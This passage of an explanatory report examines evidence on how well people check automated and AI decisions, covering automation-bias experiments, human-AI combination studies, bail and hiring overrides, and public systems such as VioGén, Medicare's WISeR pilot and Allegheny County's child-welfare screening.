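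A teacher who left the harsh grade at 5 would be three points off. On average, teachers were 1.4 points off if they thought a colleague had given the grade, and 1.6 if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label added 0.3 points, which is 22% of the average error under the colleague label. With the lenient grade, teachers were about 1.9 points off under either label, but the estimate of the label's effect is imprecise, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

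The AI label led teachers to correct harsh grades less, but most of the problem was there without it. Teachers who thought a colleague had marked the work still left nearly half of the three-point error in place, even though they could have worked out the fair grade by counting. An organisation that replaced its AI with a human assistant would still need someone to check the assistant's work properly.

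It is unclear why teachers deferred more to a harsh AI. On average they rated the AI as less able than a colleague, but the difference was smaller when the grade was harsh. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, says that people read strictness as competence. But the teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying that choice.

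The label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, and little or no detectable effect on the rest. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these differences because the estimates for some groups overlap. Years of experience made no significant difference for the teachers, although it did for the radiologists. This may be because the teachers needed no special knowledge to find the right answer, only the willingness to change the grade.

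### A better AI and less effort

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the prediction by Athey and colleagues that people put in less effort when an AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which candidates had enough mathematical ability for a software job. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew which decisions were correct. Some recruiters worked alone, and others had an AI whose recommendations were right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time.

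| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the weaker AI than with the stronger one, a difference much too large to be chance. They didn't open noticeably more sections of the applications, so they probably spent the extra time thinking about the same information.

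It is much less certain that recruiters with the weaker AI made better decisions. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance. On a ten-point measure that also counted confidence, they did better by about 0.2 points, which is on the edge of statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the difference in accuracy, though he is more optimistic about the effects on time and effort.

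Collins also points out that the recruiters' instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters were told that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Either the wording or the percentages might have changed how hard recruiters worked. They could hardly have learned the difference from practice, because they saw only eight practice applications with AI advice. Over eight applications, an 85% accurate AI makes about one mistake and a 75% accurate AI makes about two.

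### Rejecting good advice

Recruiters with the perfect AI rejected about 15% of its recommendations, and every rejection was a false override. They had been told it was more than 99% accurate, had received feedback on the eight practice applications, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The perfect AI raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points for very experienced recruiters and about 17 points for the others. This suggests that the independence that helps experts resist bad advice may also lead them to reject good advice.

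Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI were right only 74% of the time, so they must have rejected good advice too. They must have overturned at least 12% of the AI's correct recommendations, even if they caught none of its errors, and about 30% if they caught them all. Their problem was that they couldn't tell its good recommendations from its bad ones, and trusting it less would not have solved that.

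Doctors also make little use of some good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave the language model GPT-4 to some of 50 doctors and only the usual references to the rest. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with the model scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be chance. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have asked the model poor questions or hardly used it, so the result isn't clear evidence that they distrusted its advice.

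In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, a major reason being that they overestimated how precise their own information was. People can also have good reasons to be wary of AI. A senior radiologist involved in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* noted that many colleagues had bad experiences with older computer-aided detection systems and might distrust newer AI as a result.

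### Warnings, training and explanations

General warnings did little in these experiments. Skitka's students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right, and the pilots had just heard about the other signs of a fire. Warning people that the machine is sometimes wrong doesn't help them tell which outputs to doubt.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training specifically about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following the aid's false instructions) but not errors of omission (missing events the aid didn't announce). This is probably because an instruction from the machine can remind a trained person to check it, but nothing reminds them to look for events it missed. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to make either error. The doctors in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output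 critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but the training didn't fully protect the doctors from wrong advice.

Making people accountable may help only if they feel accountable. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, and it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. But conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so making pilots feel more accountable might not make them check more.

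Case-specific warnings look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained serious errors in three of the cases. Some doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light showing how far to trust the recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

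The traffic-light ratings came from three other language models, so the doctors who saw them got a second opinion as well as a reminder to be careful. They may have examined the doubtful cases more closely, or they may have just trusted the ratings. If they just trusted the ratings, they will miss any error that the other models also miss.

Explanations seem less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the reasons for an AI's output doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes makes people trust a wrong recommendation more. A reader may find a well-written explanation convincing even if it is false.

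### Planted errors and real ones

The machines in these experiments were wrong unusually often. They were wrong in 30% of the main set of mammograms, half of the cases for one group of doctors, and every one of the teachers' grades. A high error rate lets researchers observe how people respond to enough errors without giving each person too many cases. Each of Dratsch's radiologists saw 12 wrong suggestions in 40 mammograms. If the AI had been wrong 1% of the time, each radiologist would have needed to read about 1,200 mammograms to see as many.

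Errors are rarer in practice than in these experiments, which suggests that people will catch a smaller share of them. A doctor who finds an error in the second of six cases will probably also be more suspicious of the remaining four, while a doctor who hasn't seen one for a month has no such prompt. Tests of human readers often make the disease more common than it is in practice, too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms from women with and without cancer, whereas fewer than one woman in 100 has it in ordinary screening.

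Like the testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt study, participants usually know that someone will examine their decisions, but they have little to lose. The teachers earned a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey, and no real pupil received the grade. A doctor who misses an error in a written case harms nobody. The experiments don't show whether being observed or having little to lose influences participants more.

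A radiologist who uses the same product for a year can also learn where it tends to fail, for example on a certain type of implant, and check those images more closely. She can't learn this in an experiment that lasts an hour or two.

Studies of ordinary practice avoid some of these problems, but they seldom show which advice was wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, so there was no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's text, though they could still have accepted a wrong diagnosis and written it up in their own words.

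## Does a human check improve the final decision?

A human check reduces the number of wrong decisions only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. A reviewer who catches half of a machine's errors can still make the final decisions worse if she changes too many outputs that were right.

### Errors removed and errors added

Let *p* be the machine's error rate, *c* the catch rate (counting only errors that the reviewer replaces with the right answer), and *f* the share of right outputs that she overrides. Her review changes accuracy by

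*p* × *c* − (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Suppose a loan-scoring system misjudges 3% of applicants. An officer reviews its recommendations, correcting half of the wrong ones and overriding 2% of the right ones. In 1,000 files, she corrects 15 errors and adds about 19 of her own, so accuracy falls from 97% to about 96.6%.

The same officer would improve the results of a worse system:

| Machine errors per 1,000 files | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
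|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 30 | 15 | 19 | 34 |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

She corrects as many errors as she adds when the system is wrong just under 4% of the time, or *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*) in general. If a bank bought a better scoring system and kept the same officers, a check that used to help could therefore start to do harm. The figures in the table are based on her behaving the same way whatever the system's quality. In practice, she might override a better system less often, and so both correct and add fewer errors.

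The formula also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. At a 3% error rate, the officer's review does more good than harm if an uncorrected error is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a false override. With permission prompts, the difference in harm can be much larger. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a programmer stops 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did, and refuses 3% of the safe ones. She refuses about 220 safe commands for each dangerous one she stops. If a needless refusal takes a minute of her time and a dangerous command would destroy a month's work, her check is still better than none.

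### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. To compare results on different scales, the paper used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

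Adding a person to an AI gave worse results than using the AI alone when the AI was better than people (*g* = −0.54). When people were better, the combination gave better results than either alone (*g* = 0.46). In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as the loan officer does.

In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks:

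| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI's error rate was the same in both tasks, so the different results came from what people did with its answers. People classifying birds raised accuracy from 73% to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. People judging hotel reviews lowered accuracy by four points. If they corrected a third of the AI's errors, for example, they must also have overridden about 18% of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

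Beating the better of the person and the machine working alone is a demanding standard. An organisation may not know in advance which is better, and the one that scores higher in an experiment may do so partly by luck. Results also varied greatly between experiments. The combination did worse than the better of the two when people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). It did slightly better when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. The first result is more relevant here because accepting or refusing a machine's proposal is a choice from fixed options.

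Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They used 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). The combination tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of the task.

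AI agents did nearly all the work of this second review, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step, which they call a sanity check. Another AI model audited the numbers from 30 papers and found no mistakes, but a sample of that size could be free of mistakes even if the numbers from nearly one paper in ten contained them. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models it covers are probably older than those people use now.

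### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 patient records. They saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of the conditions they were looking for have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

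The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' assessments about 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. The assessments became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when the AI was uncertain. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort probably wasn't the main problem.

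Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own judgement, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of being ill, and the radiologist sees a shadow that raises it to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The AI's prediction is also 75%. If the AI relied on the same shadow, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 75%. If she treats the prediction as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by 3 again, to 9 to 1, and becomes 90% sure the patient is ill. In the researchers' model, a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight only misses some of the information it offers, but one who counts the same evidence twice can make worse decisions than if she had never seen the prediction.

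The clinical history, which the AI didn't have because it used only the X-ray, did bring radiologists' assessments 4% closer to the specialists' judgement. An ideal combination of a radiologist's judgement and the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than 86% of radiologists. But radiologists combined the two badly, so Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction.

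### Managers and judges who overrule the machine

Managers and judges whose decisions affect real people also overrule machines, and their results are no better. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. An earlier version of the paper says that the firms introduced the test at 131 locations and that it increased the time new workers stayed by about 15%. ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, an article for recruiters, gives the sample as 300,000 hires.

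Managers could overrule the hiring test's recommendations. Among managers with similar applicants, hires tended to leave sooner when the manager seemed to overrule the test more often. If these managers had mostly been acting on useful information that the test lacked, their exceptions should have improved hiring. But length of stay is an imperfect measure of a good hire, since a manager may prefer an excellent worker who leaves after a year to a poor one who stays for three.

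*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm added up points for factors such as age and previous arrests, then recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. They overrode 18% of the recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

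It is hard to tell whether those overrides were right, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. A strict judge may also see less misconduct because she releases fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They could estimate this because the court assigned judges more or less at random. The most lenient judges released defendants whom stricter judges would have detained, and the court recorded how those defendants behaved.

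About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The rate was 15.9% among the defendants they released, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone, which suggests that the judges were detaining people who were safer than those they let go. The 14.7% estimate has a margin of error of about two points, so this comparison is much less certain than the one with the algorithm.

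The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified them from override rates alone. Years of experience made no detectable difference, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. Judges' results in the first half of their cases helped predict their results in the second, so the differences weren't just luck.

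The better judges seem to have made good use of information that the algorithm ignored. In a survey about setting money bail, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

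These judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. An official with time to interview people and make enquiries might add more to an algorithm's recommendation than the judges did.

### More willingness to use the machine, but no gain in accuracy

Letting people correct an algorithm can make them more willing to use it. In an experiment described in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs), Sele and Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could choose advice from a statistical model or from other people. They knew that the two sources were equally accurate, but not that their estimates were almost identical.

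When students had to accept the model's advice unchanged, 66% preferred the model. Letting them adjust the advice raised that share by seven percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did, they tended to make smaller changes. An employer could easily take the students' greater confidence as a sign that the check was working.

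Lawmakers also rely on human review to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had already done a short task, and the professionals' pay depended on how someone they had chosen had performed. Some professionals worked alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told them which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

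The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. They didn't follow either AI closely. Even when one applicant had a much higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. So reviewers can reject many of an AI's recommendations and still pass on its bias, if they don't reject the biased ones more often than the rest.

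In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals discussed how they made such decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted. A reviewer like this may recognise that a recommendation is discriminatory and still not regard it as an error.

### What a person can add

A person can improve on a machine's decision by using relevant information that the machine lacks. The clinical history gave the radiologists this advantage, and the best judges seem to have had a similar one. But the weaker judges had access to the same kind of information and used it badly. A bank that lets officers override a score because they have met the applicant should therefore check whether those overrides turn out to be right.

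Human review may also help in unusual cases. A machine is more likely to be wrong about a case unlike those it learned from, and the formula favours review when *p* is larger. But the reviewer may also find the case harder. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues that used examples unlike the AI's training data. On three challenging tasks, people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone.

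People can also help if they make different mistakes from the machine. Suppose an AI is wrong about 3% of yes-or-no questions, and a person who can't see its answers is wrong about 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong only 0.3% of the time, so the person would disagree with nine out of ten of the AI's errors. But they would disagree on about 12% of all questions, and the AI would be right in nearly four-fifths of those cases. Always siding with the person would therefore raise the error rate from 3% to 10%, though a closer look at the disputed cases could lower it. If the person and the AI make mistakes on the same cases, such as blurred X-rays, their agreement is little evidence that the answer is right.

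Reviewers may also improve if they find out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the studies in the first Vaccaro review and found better joint results where people received both AI explanations and feedback on outcomes. The studies differed in other ways, so the feedback may not have caused the improvement.

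### Older machines and newer ones

Much of this evidence concerns systems that are simple by 2026 standards. The radiologists' AI dates from 2019 and could read only images, partly because privacy rules made clinical histories hard to obtain for training. The bail algorithm ignored most of the written report. A current language model can read such documents if an organisation gives it access, so some information that only people could use then may no longer give them an advantage.

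Improvements in AI don't seem to have been enough to eliminate the losses from combining people and AI. *Confirmation bias* points out that the first Vaccaro review found no overall gain or loss when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss appeared again in newer studies of generative AI. If AI error rates keep falling, reviewers will have to make fewer false overrides to avoid doing harm.

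These studies also cover tasks that a person or a machine could do alone, and that usually have one answer researchers can mark as right. An engineer who approves a million lines of code from AI agents couldn't have written them herself in the time available, and she may be able to send the work back for changes several times before she accepts it. How often radiologists and judges catch a machine's errors, or wrongly overrule it, is therefore a poor guide to how often she would.

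## What happened where human sign-off was meant to protect the public?

Researchers could estimate whether the bail judges in the previous section were right to override an algorithm, but few public systems make such an estimate possible. Often the only published figure is how often officials disagree with the machine. A low figure may mean that the machine is usually right, but it may also mean that officials have no time to check the result, no power to change it, or something to lose by disagreeing.

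### Job centres in Poland

*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* describes a scoring system that job centres in Poland used from 2014 to 2019 to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles after a computer-based interview. The possible answers were fixed in advance. In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas reports that one question asked for the main obstacle to returning to work and offered 22 answers. A mother with no childcare and no bus service could give only one of those obstacles in response.

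An algorithm scored the answers and used the score to assign each person a profile, which determined what help they could apply for. It put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Niklas reports that the rules made profiles difficult to change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut large numbers of people out of employment programmes and left them no right of appeal. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, gathered statistics from 100 labour offices, interviewed officials and unemployed people, and called for a right of appeal.

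The best-supported explanation for why clerks left profiles unchanged here is that they had little authority to correct them, even when they might see that one was wrong. A clerk's acceptance of a profile is therefore not evidence that it was right. She may have had more influence during the interview, when someone had to match what the person said to one of the fixed answers.

### Police risk scores in Spain

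Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. An officer asks her a set of questions and enters the answers, and the software produces a risk level from none to extreme. The level affects how the police protect her, from occasional discreet checks at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* says officers can, in theory, raise the level by hand if they think the danger is greater.

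Officials told the New York Times that police officers accept the risk score about 95% of the time (*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024). *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by Eticas, a group that studies algorithms, gives the same figure. AlgorithmWatch attributes it to a 2014 study, so all three sources may be repeating one old measurement.

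According to the New York Times, about 8% of the women whom the algorithm put at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, reported being harmed again. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

The numbers don't show that officers should have raised those 55 scores. If most women in the system have low scores, most of the killings could happen among them even if the scores rank women's risk well. To judge the officers, we would need to know what they knew about each woman when they accepted her score, and whether the women whose scores they raised were in more danger than the rest. Still, a one-in-seven chance of further harm is high for a level called "low", and an officer who reads that word without knowing the number may be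 falsely reassured.

Outsiders have had little chance to investigate. The interior ministry refused to give Eticas its data, and BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that it has rarely let academics use the data either. The ministry told elDiario.es that Eticas's audit lacked rigour because it rested on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments. That is a fair objection to conclusions drawn from the interviews, but not to the 95% figure, which predates the audit.

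Officers had the power to overrule the score and training in when to do so, so lack of authority doesn't explain the 95%. The published evidence isn't enough to tell whether the scores were usually reasonable, officers were in a hurry, or they deferred to the software. In January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul of the program after questions about its effectiveness, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

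### Two insurers in court

Patients in the United States are suing two health insurers, alleging that software refused treatment while doctors appeared to make the decisions. Neither case has gone to trial, so most of what follows is allegation.

Cigna uses its "procedure-to-diagnosis" software, PxDx, to review claims for payment. In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), plaintiffs suing the company allege that its doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims en masse "without meaningful medical review", and that California law required an individual examination. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna called the suit baseless and said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

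The case has narrowed since it began in July 2023. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge dismissed some claims as too late and agreed that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. A fourth left the case on 12 August 2026, leaving two named plaintiffs, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). On 24 August both sides asked the court to extend its deadlines.

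If the plaintiffs are right, Cigna's doctors could have approved each claim but rubber-stamped the denials. The ruling on standing concerned whether PxDx had handled those patients' claims, so it didn't settle how the doctors reviewed them. Patients usually can't see which software their insurer used.

The parties in the case against UnitedHealth disagree about whether software made the coverage decisions. The families of two dead patients sued in 2023 over nH Predict, a tool from the company's subsidiary naviHealth. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, summarises the allegation that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used the program to deny coverage in breach of patients' insurance agreements. The plaintiffs say it overrode doctors' judgement about care after a hospital stay. A spokesperson for Optum, the division that includes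 naviHealth, said the tool is not used to make coverage determinations, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether the tool had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases, but the judge refused. According to Becker's, the court ordered the company in March 2026 to hand over documents, granting the plaintiffs' requests at least in part in six of seven categories. The ruling concerned access to evidence and did not decide whether the software had denied anyone care.

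In May the court reset the timetable for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action on behalf of patients. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows that by 17 August the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline. Evidence about how often staff departed from the tool's output, and what happened to them when they did, would do much to show who had real authority.

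### Medicare's pilot

More is known about WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme mainly for older people. It began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run for six years. Doctors who want assurance that Medicare will pay for certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, must request approval beforehand. In each state, a private company uses AI to help assess the requests.

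In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says it wants the companies to approve requests automatically wherever possible, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Companies normally have three days to answer, or two in urgent cases. A doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another physician, and patients can appeal if Medicare then denies the claim. The required human review therefore covers only decisions that could keep a patient from getting treatment, and not wrong approvals, which cost Medicare money.

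Early figures from Texas suggest that physician review made a difference. *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (Medicare Policy Initiative, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that about 62% of requests were approved at first, rising to 84% after physician review. Physicians therefore approved nearly three-fifths of the requests that had not been approved at first. If they saw the same paperwork as the software, they were not rubber-stamping its refusals. But some requesting doctors may have sent better paperwork the second time. The software may also have held back requests because it couldn't approve them, without proposing a refusal.

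In Washington state, by contrast, the programme's contractor, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued for the programme's records. EFF says Virtix and one other company together denied over 20,000. If Virtix followed the rules, a clinician reviewed each of its refusals. Those clinicians may have been correcting doctors who asked for unnecessary treatment, or they may have been agreeing with the software. The number of refusals doesn't show which, and EFF gives no figures for how often clinicians reversed the software or how long they spent on a case.

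Medicare gives the companies a reason to refuse treatment by paying them a share of the money their reviews save. The share is up to 25%, according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the programme. The newsletter also reports that the agency's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". The agency says it audits decisions, pays nothing for a refusal that a patient overturns on appeal, and can expel companies that are often wrong. EFF found that a low quality score cuts a company's payments by only 5% to 10%. A company with a 25% share would earn nothing if its clinician approved a $1,000 injection and $250 if she refused it, unless someone appealed successfully. A low quality score would reduce that $250 to no less than $225.

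This is evidence of an incentive, but it doesn't prove that any clinician acted on it. The records also suggest that the companies weren't ready. One request went unanswered for 83 days. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, Ohio's contractor, told the agency that its software was not fully tested. It said it would approve every request until testing was complete, so a 100% approval rate in those weeks would have meant only that nobody was checking the requests.

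HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports on a study of more than 310 million patient records, in which Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, steroid injections in the spine fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. A count of correct and incorrect refusals would answer that, but a drop in treatment is equally likely whether the check works well or badly.

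In July 2026 the Senate voted 50–46 against repealing the programme, according to Common Dreams' *'Their Goal Is to Destroy Medicare'*. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that in the first three months the agency demanded information or corrective plans from at least four of the six companies, and that it still plans to add services.

### A signature on invented cases

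Lawyers have more freedom than a job-centre clerk or an insurer's reviewer, since they can refuse to sign a document. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One lawyer did the research, and the court found that the other signed the filing without reading any of the cases it cited.

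He had the authority to refuse, and looking up a case takes a few minutes, but he trusted a long-standing colleague, as the Greek teachers described earlier tended to defer to a colleague's grade. The airline's lawyers searched for the decisions, couldn't find several of them, and told the court. The two lawyers then stood by the invented cases, which was part of the reason for the fine. The patients in the insurance cases had no opposing lawyer to check the software's work.

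### The screeners of Allegheny County

In one public system, people did resist scores that were wrong. Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to "screen in" a report of possible abuse or neglect, which means sending a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave these workers a risk score from 1 to 20. The software used public records about everyone involved to predict whether each child would be removed from home and whether the child would be reported to the hotline again. The worker saw the highest score for any child on the case. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen the case out.

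The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the software had calculated some scores from missing histories. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores workers saw and what the workers did. The study used 11,802 calls from before and after the launch, leaving out cases that the law required the county to investigate.

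The workers did use the tool. They screened in about 45% of cases before and after its introduction, but the cases they chose afterwards matched the scores better. They screened in 71% of the cases that qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58% before.

Workers and their supervisors also overrode the mandatory label in about a third of cases, screening in only 66% of those that carried it. They were more willing to override it when it was wrong, screening in 57% of the cases labeled by mistake, even though they didn't know the software was faulty. The other 43% isn't the share of mistakes they caught, because a case that should have narrowly missed the label might still deserve a visit.

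They were better at resisting scores that were too low. These are the figures for cases where the screen showed a score between 11 and 15:

| | Score shown was too low | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Workers screened in | almost 60% | about 30% |
| Of those, social workers opened a case | more than half | 15% |

If workers had just followed the score on the screen, the two figures in the first row would have been the same. The second row suggests the extra investigations were worthwhile, though nobody visited the families workers screened out. Even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low, workers screened in high-risk cases as often as they did when the mandatory label appeared. When the score was too high, there was no such clear pattern except at the very top of the scale.

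The workers may never have suspected that a particular score was wrong. They had listened to the caller, and a report of, say, a child left alone overnight was reason enough to investigate whatever the score. They could also check the county's records, which still showed the correct history, and they had time to read them. A Cigna doctor could have used a patient's file in the same way, but the plaintiffs allege that the doctors never looked. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to override the score, which made overrides harder but not rare, whereas the Polish rules left clerks little room to correct a profile.

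In Spain, police officers also hear from the victim directly and can raise her score, but they seldom do. This may be because they turn her account into answers for the software, whereas in Allegheny the call and the score were separate sources of information. But the two studies measured different things, and the Spanish scores may have needed less correction.

De-Arteaga and colleagues were studying past decisions, so they could not test which of the workers' advantages mattered. Many of the errors in the scores were also small. The tool showed no reasons for its scores, and they think reasons could have either exposed the fault or persuaded workers not to open the original records. They especially stress that the workers had learned to screen calls before the score existed, and ask whether people who started the job afterwards would do as well.

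## Will there be enough people able to check?

Future reviewers may lack the experience and time that helped call workers in Allegheny County resist wrong scores. If AI produces more work to review, each reviewer will have less time for each item. If AI also takes over the tasks beginners learn from, fewer people will know what to look for.

### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

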